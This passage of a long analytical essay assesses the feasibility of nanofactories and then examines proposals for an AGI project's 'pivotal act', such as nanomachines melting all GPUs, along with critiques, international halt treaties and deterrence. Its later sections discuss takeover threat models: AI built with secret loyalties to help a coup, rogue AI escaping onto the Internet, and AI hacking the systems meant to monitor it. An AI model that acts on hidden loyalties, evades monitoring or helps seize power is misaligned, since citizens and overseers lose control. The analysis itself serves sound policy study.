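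This is weak evidence about nanofactories. As GiveWell points out, the report devotes only two pages to the subject and cites little besides the Drexler–Smalley letters, the 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and Whitesides's opinion. The annex also describes an assembler that picks atoms out of its environment, whereas a nanofactory would receive purified chemicals in a sealed box. The Royal Society had better support for its observation that there had been no practical experimental progress in twenty years.

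The American review was more thorough. Congress had ordered a study of whether materials and devices could be made by molecular self-assembly, in which molecules jostle about in a fluid until they settle into a stable structure. A committee of the National Research Council held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and decided to consider molecular manufacturing as well. The resulting chapter appeared in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006).

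The committee concluded that self-assembly works for materials and fairly simple devices. It fails for very complex ones because it cannot correct mistakes. If each of N steps goes wrong with probability e, the chance of a perfect product is (1 − e)ᴺ. If each part takes one step and one step in a thousand goes wrong, a product with 100 parts is perfect about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 10,000 parts is perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts.

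Positional chemistry should make fewer mistakes, but its error rate would have to be very low. If a fabricator built Phoenix's block of 1.4 billion atoms one atom at a time, it could make no more than about one mistake in two billion steps to have an even chance of a perfect block. Designers could relax this requirement by tolerating some flaws or by testing parts and discarding bad ones. Drexler's letter relied on such methods, which ordinary factories also use.

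The committee thought a system for making large objects would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency, all at once. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would achieve, because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It also observed that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

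It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. The comparison is apt because a rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

The committee also weakened Smalley's point about water by noting that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. It recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theory. GiveWell quotes interview notes alleging that leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington had pressed for a negative verdict, and that the recommendation disappeared from the executive summary.

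### CRN's missed dates

In 2003 CRN said that molecular manufacturing might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. It later revised these dates to 2010–2015, 2015–2020 and 2020–2025. All of these dates have passed, and no one has built a nanofactory or even a fabricator that could go into one.

Treder estimated that the forecast had slipped by about five years in the five years since CRN began, so the technology was no closer. He was encouraged by mainstream scientists, whose estimates he thought had moved from "never" to perhaps around 2030. He also believed that CRN and its allies had apparently won the argument over feasibility, but this was premature because the National Research Council had left the question open two years earlier.

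Phoenix had been more careful before CRN existed. In a July 2002 essay for Nanotechnology Now, he argued that nobody could give a sensible timeline for an assembler because too many things could delay it, many of them unrelated to technology. A year later, he told readers of the Federation of American Scientists' report that there was very little doubt it would arrive within three decades, or by 2033.

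The missed dates show that CRN could not tell how long the work would take, which undermines its claim that governments had to act at once, but they do not show that nanofactories are impossible. A global administration begun in 2003 and built over the twenty years Treder allowed would have opened in 2023, before there were any nanofactories to administer. Smalley remarked that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Drexler quoted this against him in 2003, but the first half of the remark fits CRN's forecasts well.

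### What five specialists told Open Philanthropy

The Open Philanthropy Project, then part of GiveWell, reviewed the risks of molecular manufacturing in 2015. It did not try to judge the technical arguments itself and relied mainly on conversations with five people. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the review, had worked with Drexler at Oxford. The review concentrates on Drexler's views because few other people had worked on the subject. Beckstead found no generally accepted proof that molecular manufacturing is feasible or that it is not.

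The five mostly thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, since living cells already contain machines that build molecules. They disagreed about how far it could go and how soon. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised programme might build them in that time. Adam Marblestone, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought serious risks were extremely unlikely to appear in the same period. Moriarty guessed, optimistically, that in about 30 years researchers might build small three-dimensional particles atom by atom, by a method that would not scale up.

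So far events fit the cautious forecasts better, though nobody tested Drexler's condition by starting the programme he wanted.

The review also covered whether a nanofactory could take the world by surprise. Drexler expected attentive observers to see it coming, because stiffer structures and devices with more moving parts would have to appear first. Phoenix claimed that a secret government project might escape notice. Marblestone doubted this, because gaps in chemical shipments, budgets and researchers' time would reveal the project. He also expected secrecy to slow the work, since early science depends on lucky discoveries that a central plan might exclude.

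One private venture suggests that observers can miss research on molecular manufacturing. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* mentions a scientist who in 2008 joined Nanofactory Corporation, a company working on diamond-based nanotechnology with two of the field's most prominent advocates. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the company in 2017. Yet in 2015 Open Philanthropy had reported no focused research effort anywhere. Nanofactory Corporation was not a secret weapons programme, but the reviewers were looking specifically for research like its own.

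### The case against diamond machines

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, accepted that nanoscale machines were possible, because cells are full of them. He had doubts about rigid diamond machines designed like ordinary machinery on a tiny scale, where surfaces stick together strongly and heat keeps everything shaking. Jones argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that nobody knew whether complex diamond machines could survive such conditions. If they worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures, he thought, they would have almost no economic importance.

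Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of his objections were well-known "research challenges, not showstoppers". (Diamondoid mechanosynthesis is positional chemistry that builds diamond-like solids.) They were right that a known problem need not be fatal, but it still has to be solved.

Of Jones's conditions, the need for a vacuum is less serious than the need for refrigeration, because a nanofactory could keep a vacuum inside a sealed case. Phoenix's tabletop factory gives off about 200 kilowatts of heat, and removing that much at very low temperatures would take many times more power than the factory uses. A factory that needed so much cooling would be large and conspicuous, so much of CRN's worry about smuggling would no longer apply.

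*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines how far research on tiny diamond-based machines had got and how much machine learning might speed it up. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials, wrote it after Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a hostile AI might use such machines to kill people, and consulted Moriarty about the experiments. Titotal described the post as an investigation of this one method, not a rebuttal of worries about AI in general.

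### What probes can build

Scanning probe microscopes can already move individual atoms to chosen positions. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2016, a group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by shifting chlorine atoms on a copper surface. These patterns are flat, and the atoms stay in place only at low temperatures because they are weakly bound to the surface.

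Stronger bonds are more useful for building things. The National Academy of Sciences' committee described a method from the 1990s in which a probe removes selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. The remaining hydrogen is stable at room temperature and acts as a stencil for further chemistry. In 2004, Australian researchers used the method to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon at chosen sites. They needed an atomically flat surface and a tungsten tip that ended in a single atom. Zyvex Labs, an American company, has sold equipment for this patterning since 2022.

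The committee estimated that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. But industry would still be patterning surfaces, and a machine that patterns surfaces cannot copy itself.

The most relevant recent result comes from a 2026 paper on tools that move pairs of carbon atoms, the basic operation in many designs for building diamond. Next Big Future's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* describes the work, which relied on extreme vacuum, very low temperatures and specially built microscopes. Next Big Future pieced together part of its account from patents and one participant's statements, so the details are uncertain. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that at least one carbon reaction belongs on Smalley's short list.

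It is still far from a factory. Even 999 pairs contain fewer than 2,000 atoms, and one of Phoenix's blocks contains about 700,000 times as many. His fabricator would have to place about 130,000 atoms a second to finish the block in three hours. A probe that placed one pair every minute would take more than 1,300 years to build the same block.

Plans for closing this gap have not been carried out. *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006), a web page since updated, lists a research proposal for a complete nanofactory programme and two surveys of the probe technology it would need. All three have original dates from 2008 to 2010 and a second date of 2025. The Foresight Institute (2023) published several proposed designs for molecular manufacturing systems, each with an animation of how it would work.

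### Machines made of DNA and protein

Drexler has long favoured starting instead with soft biological molecules that assemble themselves in water, then using them to build stiffer machines in stages until a dry nanofactory becomes possible.

The first stage has advanced a good deal. DNA origami, which dates from 2006, uses short strands of DNA to fold a long strand into a chosen shape. In 2018 researchers in Munich built a DNA arm that electric fields could swing in milliseconds. In 2013 chemists in Manchester made a small molecular machine that joins amino acids, the units of proteins, in a set order. The machine took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds about 20 a second.

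Soft machines have trouble with precision because heat makes them tremble. An arm typically trembles by √(E/s), where s is its stiffness and E is the thermal energy, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre trembles by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring atoms in diamond. An arm a thousand times softer trembles by about 0.64 nanometres, so it could easily miss its target by several atoms.

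Drexler's proposed first machine avoids the problem by working with larger pieces. He described it to Open Philanthropy as a kind of 3D printer that would work in solution and move in steps of about a nanometre. Its head would uncover chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. He acknowledged that the machine would be too soft to position small molecules.

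Later machines would have to be stiffer and depend less on the liquid, which delivers molecules without conveyors and turns them every possible way until they fit. Drexler suggested first controlling the molecules' position mechanically while the liquid still turned them, then gradually removing the liquid. He had not written much about how this would be done. Jones told Beckstead's team that it was completely unclear how anyone would make this transition, though he could not rule it out.

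### What better design would not remove

AI has transformed protein design. In 2024 David Baker won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Researchers can now use a program to design a protein that folds into a particular shape, though they still have to make and test the candidates because many fail.

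This success depended on two things that hard nanotechnology lacks. First, AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. No comparable collection exists for positional chemistry, though simulations could supply some of the missing data. Second, cells can already make proteins. A designer can send a sequence to a company that makes the DNA, and bacteria then produce the protein, but there is no equivalent way to have a diamond gear made from its design.

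Drexler made much the same distinction in 2015. He said that soft nanotechnology is difficult to design but relatively simple to fabricate, whereas hard nanotechnology is simple to design but nobody can yet fabricate it. AI-aided design should therefore help most at the beginning of his route, where it might produce better self-assembling parts. It would help much less with building the first hard machines, for which engineers have had plausible drawings since 1992.

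Even if researchers could design every part of a fabricator perfectly, they would still need a tool that can recharge and repeat its reaction billions of times without damage. They would have to measure how often it fails in practice, then build thousands of working copies before they had a factory to build them with. They would also have to supply the copies with pure ingredients, carry away the heat and join the products into something large enough to use. Better designs could make each of these jobs easier, but researchers would still have to do them with the equipment that exists at the time.

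The jobs also have to happen in order, because each generation of machines builds the next. A route with ten generations, each taking one year to design and two years to build and test, would take 30 years. If AI reduced the design time to nothing, it would still take 20. Automated laboratories could shorten the building and testing, and accurate simulation might let researchers skip some generations. The claim that a superintelligent system would develop molecular manufacturing quickly depends mostly on how many generations it could skip.

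## The proposal to use molecular manufacturing to stop rival AGI projects

In one later proposal for using molecular manufacturing, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above, would have it design nanomachines that stop everyone else from building AGI. The proposal depends on a rapid jump to working nanomachines.

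Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the 1997 argument about nanopowers, did the most to develop the idea. He helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. CRN and its critics had argued about how to keep anyone from dominating the world with nanofactories, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implies that a small group may have to overpower everybody else, at least for one purpose, for anyone to survive.

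### Why one safe AGI would not be enough

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that AGI would probably kill everyone, because nobody had solved the alignment problem of making such a powerful system reliably do what its builders want. Even if one careful project solved it, less careful projects would still be running. He expected that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Weaker groups would follow, because AI processors are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He thought that if the largest companies all held back, they would only delay the point at which someone could destroy the world.

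Suppose that each of the five followers has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it rises to about 97 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Yudkowsky was not reassured by the prospect of one responsible company. The result depends heavily on the risk from each project, which he thought was very high.

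He concluded that the first project needs a pivotal act, a single action that ends the danger from later projects. Building a weak and harmless AI would not count. He wrote that a sponge is harmless too, but making one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a page on a website about AI alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, even though dealing would continue, while dealing 1 per cent more slowly would change little. Curing cancer does not qualify, and a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies is a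 borderline case.

MIRI (2017) used similar reasoning when it described its strategy, working backwards from a good long-term future. It thought people could choose such a future wisely only after a stable period without the threat of imminent catastrophe. To reach that period, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period". MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was for a well-run project to build an AGI with only the minimum necessary abilities and use it to automate a small set of engineering tasks. MIRI was describing how things might go well, and did not claim that any existing project was fit to carry out the plan.

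### Why destroying processors became the standard example

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was using nanomachines to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips that developers use to train most large AI systems. Every rival needs processors, so a project that destroyed them all would not have to identify its rivals, persuade them or predict which were dangerous.

Engineering tasks such as inventing nanotechnology also seemed safer to give an early AGI than political ones. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a possible system that understands matter extremely well but has little or no ability to model human minds. Such a system might be able to invent nanotechnology but be less able to manipulate its operators.

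In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denied that he was advocating the example. He thought it would be needlessly difficult to make nanomachines hunt for processors safely in an environment as complex as the Earth's surface. All the pivotal acts he knew of were too extreme for respectable politics, so he chose one he could disown if anyone was outraged. He called it "a mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop other projects. If it were not an overestimate, he said, it would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the correct answer.

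He rejected only this particular act, and argued that some act requiring nearly as much power was necessary. Critics can therefore fairly use the example to examine the political consequences, but they should not present it as his plan.

The example would also break the main safety rule of the earlier debate, the Foresight Guidelines' prohibition on free-living replicators. A wiki page also called *Pivotal act* quotes a version of the example from a 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." An AGI project that followed this version would deliberately build such replicators.

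### Whether a weaker act could work

Yudkowsky claimed that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Such an act would have to be weak enough for a harmless AI to carry out, strong enough to stop all other AGI projects, and impossible for people to do without AI. He saw no reason for such an act to exist. People who want to stop AGI face opponents about as capable as themselves, so they would need an AI that can do things they could not work out on their own.

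The argument works against a small group with no official power. It is weaker against governments, which could already close chip factories and large data centres if they agreed to. A change in political opinion could therefore make it possible to stop rival AGI projects without any superhuman technology.

Other proposed pivotal acts are less destructive. Arbital describes a hypothetical AGI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster, so that in one year they could do 500,000 researcher-years of work on the alignment problem. In a comment on a later essay, a defender of pivotal acts suggested that thousands of such copies could monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene only where necessary, without mass destruction of property.

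This would do much less damage, but it would not remove the danger of domination. Whoever ran the copies would have a staff that could do decades of planning in the time a rival government took to hold one meeting. They could use that staff to win a war or an election as well as to study AI.

### What else the same machines could do

A capability built for protection can be repurposed for domination. This is easier when the original purpose requires a more powerful capability, and stopping all AGI projects would require a very powerful one.

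| Requirement | Why it is needed to stop AGI | How it would serve conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Global reach | One surviving project in any country could build an unsafe AGI | No government, army or household would be out of range |
| Covert production | Rivals might attack the project if they knew what it was preparing | Victims would have no time to prepare a defence |
| Defeat of state resistance | Governments would try to protect their processors and arrest the people responsible | Nobody could force the project to stop at processors |
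| Continued enforcement | Manufacturers could build new processors | The project could watch and control industry indefinitely |

All four would also be useful to a conqueror. Only the list of targets and the rules about what to leave alone are specific to the protective act. These are instructions to the system, and changing them is much easier than building the capability.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can build an AI able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. He was explaining why useful AIs would also be able to do harm, but the argument applies equally to what their operators could do with them. He has acknowledged elsewhere that if nanomachines could seek out and melt processors, it would probably not be much harder to have them melt other things, or to use them as a threat.

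Overcoming state resistance is the most important requirement, because it rules out a brief, tidy intervention. In the discussion below Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), a commenter asked what the project would do after melting the processors. The commenter argued that every government would regard the project as an enemy and, unless it could defeat their armed forces, would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and resume the race with even less trust. The commenter concluded that the AI team would practically have to become a world government.

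A defender agreed that melting the processors would not be enough without a way to stop people from making new ones. He suggested that mass persuasion might avoid a war, or that the nanomachines could be very hard to get rid of. The commenter replied that persuasion on that scale would also amount to ruling the world, and that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU.

Evasion would make repurposing more likely even if the project started with good intentions. Developers could switch to ordinary processors, which also run hospitals, banks and power grids. The project would then have to let the developers continue or put more kinds of computer under its control. Each extension of control might be a reasonable response to the last evasion, but together they could make most of the economy dependent on the project's permission.

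The more completely and permanently an act stops AGI, the closer it comes to giving whoever carries it out a decisive lead over everyone else. A less ambitious act, such as sabotaging one reckless company's data centre, does not require the ability to defeat every army, but it leaves the other projects running.

### Whether limiting the AI would limit its operators

MIRI hoped to make the first AGI safer by limiting it to specific tasks. A task-directed AGI carries out orders that it can complete with limited effort, and it can ask its users what they meant. It may also need less power than a "sovereign" AI, which would pursue long-term goals on its own.

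These limits are meant to keep the AI from doing something its users did not want, but the users themselves might want something terrible. After the AI has disabled the processors, they can give it another task. Arbital calls this an "ongoing moral hazard", since the users would be tempted for as long as they had the system. With a sovereign AI, the temptation would arise mainly during development, because its makers might be unable to redirect it afterwards. But nobody else could redirect it either, so a mistake in its goals might be permanent.

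The restricted nanofactory has the same weakness, since its lock does not restrain whoever holds the signing key. But CRN's administrator would at least be separate from most of the people using the factories, and several states could share the keys. By contrast, a project carrying out a pivotal act would hold the keys, build the machines and choose how to use them.

The project could try to bind itself by fixing the nanomachines' task permanently, like Phoenix and Treder's simplest factory with its unchangeable library. Nobody could then redirect the nanomachines to attack a parliament or a power station, or update them when engineers designed a processor that the nanomachines could not identify. If the project kept the ability to update the list of targets, it could still misuse that ability.

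The controllers could instead destroy the whole system after one use. This would be good evidence that they did not want to rule, but the effect on rival projects would last only until others rebuilt the chip factories, probably a few years. A temporary act is therefore much safer politically, but it makes sense only if governments would use the extra time to agree on something better.

Yudkowsky did not expect the power to be temporary. In a document written in November 2017 and published in 2022, he assumed that the first task-directed AGI would be far weaker than a true superintelligence and unable to defend against one. Its operators would barely be able to run it safely. They would have to supervise any other AGI project so closely that it would be simpler to do all AGI work on their own system. The result would be "a central veto authority" over any potentially world-destroying use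 of AGI.

This authority would closely resemble CRN's administrator, with advanced AI in place of nanofactories. Yudkowsky thought humanity might permanently lose most of the future's value if the commanders forbade people to enhance their intelligence or build a better AGI. He also imagined a universe in which 99.9 per cent of thinking beings had no civil rights because somebody on Earth had once decided that minds running on computers were not people. He thought this could plausibly be much worse than extinction.

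He therefore put trustworthy command first among the qualities of a good project. Everyone on its governing board should understand the danger and accept that the technical leaders may have a way to erase the AI if the board decides to publish it. The project should also be committed to the common good and put caution before its own ideas for improving the world.

These are good qualities, but most depend on the character of the people in charge. The ability to erase the AI protects against a reckless board by giving the technical leaders a veto, but nobody outside the project can overrule those leaders. Yudkowsky distrusted outside control because he thought governments would misunderstand the danger. He wrote that a single global project would probably have commanders so bad that it could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

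The need for secrecy makes outside control even harder. He expected that for at least a year the project could not yet safely perform its act, but anyone with a copy of its code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. He wanted security good enough that major governments could not easily steal the code unnoticed. The same security would keep legislators, journalists and courts from learning what the project intended to do.

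The people he trusted might not stay in charge, because the nearest government could seize the AI and arrest the team. He admits in the document that he had no idea how to protect a project from local authorities without making matters worse. The plan relies on good people being in charge, so it is much less reassuring if others could replace them by force as soon as the system works.

### Critch's objections

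Critch, an AI researcher, agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world could not safely let every project continue. But he denied that the first successful project should therefore shut down the others by force. He counted hacking, physical sabotage, threats and propaganda campaigns as force, even if nobody was hurt.

His main objection was that the intention would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. A company planning such an act would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other organisations would be reluctant to work with it. As the company grew, its staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once the company had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

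The plan could also worsen the reckless race it is meant to save the world from. Employees move between companies, so rivals would probably learn of it. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to finish first. Gubrud had identified the same problem in an arms race between nanopowers.

Critch also thought the argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumed that the AGI company must do everything itself. He thought the company would probably develop other surprising abilities before AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could help bring in regulation.

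He did want humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the Internet, but he thought AGI developers should not build or control them. This follows the same principle as Phoenix's separation of guardians from merchants. A company competing to build AGI has an obvious conflict of interest if it also decides which of its competitors are too dangerous to continue.

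In a second essay that year, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed reaching the same goal through many smaller steps by different institutions. His example was an "AI immune system" that would make the Internet much more secure and include a worldwide network of devices that could shut down equipment running rogue AIs. One country might design the devices and others install them on their own territory.

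Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the "world global dictatorship" in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. Another commenter argued that any system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably also be complex enough for the AI to hack.

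Critch's immune system closely resembles Drexler's active shield and shares its faults, including the risk that its operators would use it for domination. Critch's version would carry less of this risk if each country controlled the devices on its own territory, since no single operator could then shut down everyone else. But enforcement would be weaker, because a government could choose not to use its devices against its own AI project.

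### Whether a slower process could succeed

Many defenders of pivotal acts accepted that such acts were dangerous but thought the alternatives would fail. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments have not banned it, even though people know what a plague is and no giant industry profits from the research. He saw no reason to expect governments to do better with AI, where the dangers are harder to see and the profits are enormous. Yudkowsky told Critch to get the virus research banned first, and called Critch's proposal "a fairytale" about a brighter world.

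The comparison is good evidence that a frightening demonstration is not enough to produce a ban, but it does not rule out that some demonstration could. One commenter pointed out that a virus experiment threatens people in general, whereas an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten the officials who write the laws. The difference matters because governments act quickly when their own power is at risk.

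Wentworth went further, claiming that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for hostile reactions. Since no probability can exceed 100 per cent, a hundredfold increase is possible only if the cooperative route has at most a 1 per cent chance of working, which is an extremely pessimistic view of governments. About a year later, he wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment because the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development.

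Defenders were not confident about the act either. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a later restatement of the case, says that performing a pivotal act safely looks very difficult. If the AI might kill everyone while carrying out the act, the unilateral route has a low chance of success too, and the comparison with diplomacy becomes much closer.

A comment on Critch's second essay distinguished two meanings of "safe". An organisation that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may still make a disaster more likely overall. The writer compared this with American regulators who restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. They prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did more harm. He also worried that if people were ashamed to discuss pivotal acts, a project that did need one would have to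 improvise it at the last minute.

This is a good reason to study such acts openly, but it doesn't justify a company preparing one, which is what Critch mostly objected to. Public analysis could also help outsiders prevent abuse by showing them which capabilities to look for.

The opposing side in the same discussion thought the concept of a pivotal act drew attention to sudden, decisive actions and away from many modest changes that might work together. One critic gave planned pivotal acts only about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution. *Pivotal acts means something specific* similarly complains that the term encourages people to think of "heroic actions", which are seldom how anyone makes a complex system safer.

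Another commenter on Critch's first essay suggested a compromise in which nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that found itself able to perform one should do it. The commenter argued that such a team would have learned that AGI was very close and that regulation had failed to stop even its own project. Bad people would seize power anyway, in the commenter's view, so a rule against pivotal acts would restrain only good people.

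One problem with the rule is that many people who seize power believe they are good. It would also leave the decision to whichever team was most confident. If ten well-meaning teams each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65 per cent.

### The turn to an international halt

MIRI has moved away from the hope that a careful project would act alone. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and public communication ahead of research, and MIRI's aims included making an agreement between the major governments more likely. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

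They want governments to put powerful AI chips under international monitoring. To be cautious, they suggest that no one should have more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored all warnings, the other powers would have to be willing to destroy it.

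MIRI researchers turned this into a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train AI systems, track the chips and check how their owners used them. The researchers thought the treaty could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

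The halt would control the same hardware as Yudkowsky's nanomachines, but nobody would have to build an unprecedented weapon first. Its greatest advantage over a pivotal act is that governments would negotiate the rules in public and each would keep its army. A country that objected would be dealing with familiar states instead of an invincible company. The coalition could still abuse its power, for example by calling a competitor's harmless data centre dangerous, and Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about monitoring and violence apply to his own proposal too.

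Inspection would also be much easier than for nanofactories. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors would therefore have something scarce to track, as they do with uranium.

Molecular manufacturing would remove this advantage. If an unlocked nanofactory could make advanced processors from common chemicals, governments could no longer control AI by watching a few chip factories. A halt would then also have to cover nanofactories, which would be difficult to find. A halt would be easier to establish before the technology existed, and it would probably need to restrict AI-aided work on molecular manufacturing to last.

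Better software could weaken the halt sooner. If the limit on training were a thousandth of the computation needed to build a dangerous AI, and new methods halved the amount needed each year, the limit would stop being safe after about ten years. The proposals therefore cover research as well as chips, although research is much harder to inspect.

### Slowing down together and deterring a race

Some proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not agree to a common pause. In October 2025, the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the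 public strongly supported building it.

Governments could coordinate the pace of AI development by limiting training and raising the limit only when developers had passed agreed safety tests. Companies could still profit from AI, so they would have less reason to cheat than under a complete halt. Each could accept a delay without automatically giving the lead to a rival. But somebody would have to judge the tests, and a country that secretly ignored the limit would gain more with each month that the others waited. Yudkowsky objects that a delay only moves the deadline. That is true, but the extra time could let researchers work on alignment and governments build a system of inspection.

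OpenAI offered a voluntary version in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This would end a race without sabotage, but only if the companies agreed on who was ahead and whose values were acceptable at a time when the winner stood to gain the most.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were less hopeful about cooperation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state aggressively tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would probably sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

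In this arrangement, the power to stop an AGI project belongs to several hostile states instead of the project that finishes first. That makes world domination less likely, but it also means that a company planning a pivotal act could put itself in serious danger. States would have to detect a project in time and distinguish a bid for domination from ordinary research, and a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

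### AI-enabled coups

A repurposed AGI might most threaten the citizens of the project's own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examined how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every coup has needed. This is a version of Drexler's fear about rulers who no longer need their people.

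The Forethought researchers identified three sources of danger. A leader could replace staff with AIs loyal only to the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AIs that appear to serve an institution, so that the AIs later help with a coup. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities useful for seizing power, such as military planning or cyberattack.

A project preparing a pivotal act would have at least two of these features by design. It would keep its most powerful AI to itself, and the AI would follow its commanders' orders in an operation that other people would want to stop. A secret loyalty could also undermine Yudkowsky's requirement that the commanders be trustworthy, because one disloyal engineer might take control of a system that honest leaders believed they controlled.

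To reduce the danger, the researchers want AI companies to prohibit their systems from helping with coups, have outsiders check those systems for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions. Sharing capabilities conflicts with the argument for a pivotal act, which assumes that every additional AGI project adds to the risk of disaster. Developers could partly avoid this conflict by sharing control over one system, so that several institutions had to approve each dangerous use. An operation that depends on secrecy and speed would have difficulty getting their approval, which is also why requiring approval would be a useful safeguard.

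### How soon an AGI project could have such machines

How urgent these safeguards against nanomachines are depends on how quickly advanced AI could transform industry. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), also for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expected this to happen in three stages. AIs would first direct human workers, which might increase physical production tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories might double in number about once a year using existing physical technology. Nanotechnology would come last, and tiny machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

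These estimates are based on industrial experience and comparisons with living things, not on observations of an industry run by AI. If they are roughly right, exponential manufacturing could begin with ordinary robots, long before anyone had a nanofactory. It would also grow much more slowly at first than in Gubrud's example. Robot factories that doubled every year would only quadruple in the two years that Yudkowsky gave the first AGI project before others caught up.

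A project that had to pass through these stages could not use nanomachines in time to stop its rivals. Its growing factories would need land, power and raw materials, so governments would probably notice them and could inspect, tax or seize them. A pivotal act using nanomachines therefore requires an AGI that can go almost directly from design to working machines. With such an AGI, governments might have no chance to impose controls after it was built, and would have to agree beforehand on who could use it and for what.
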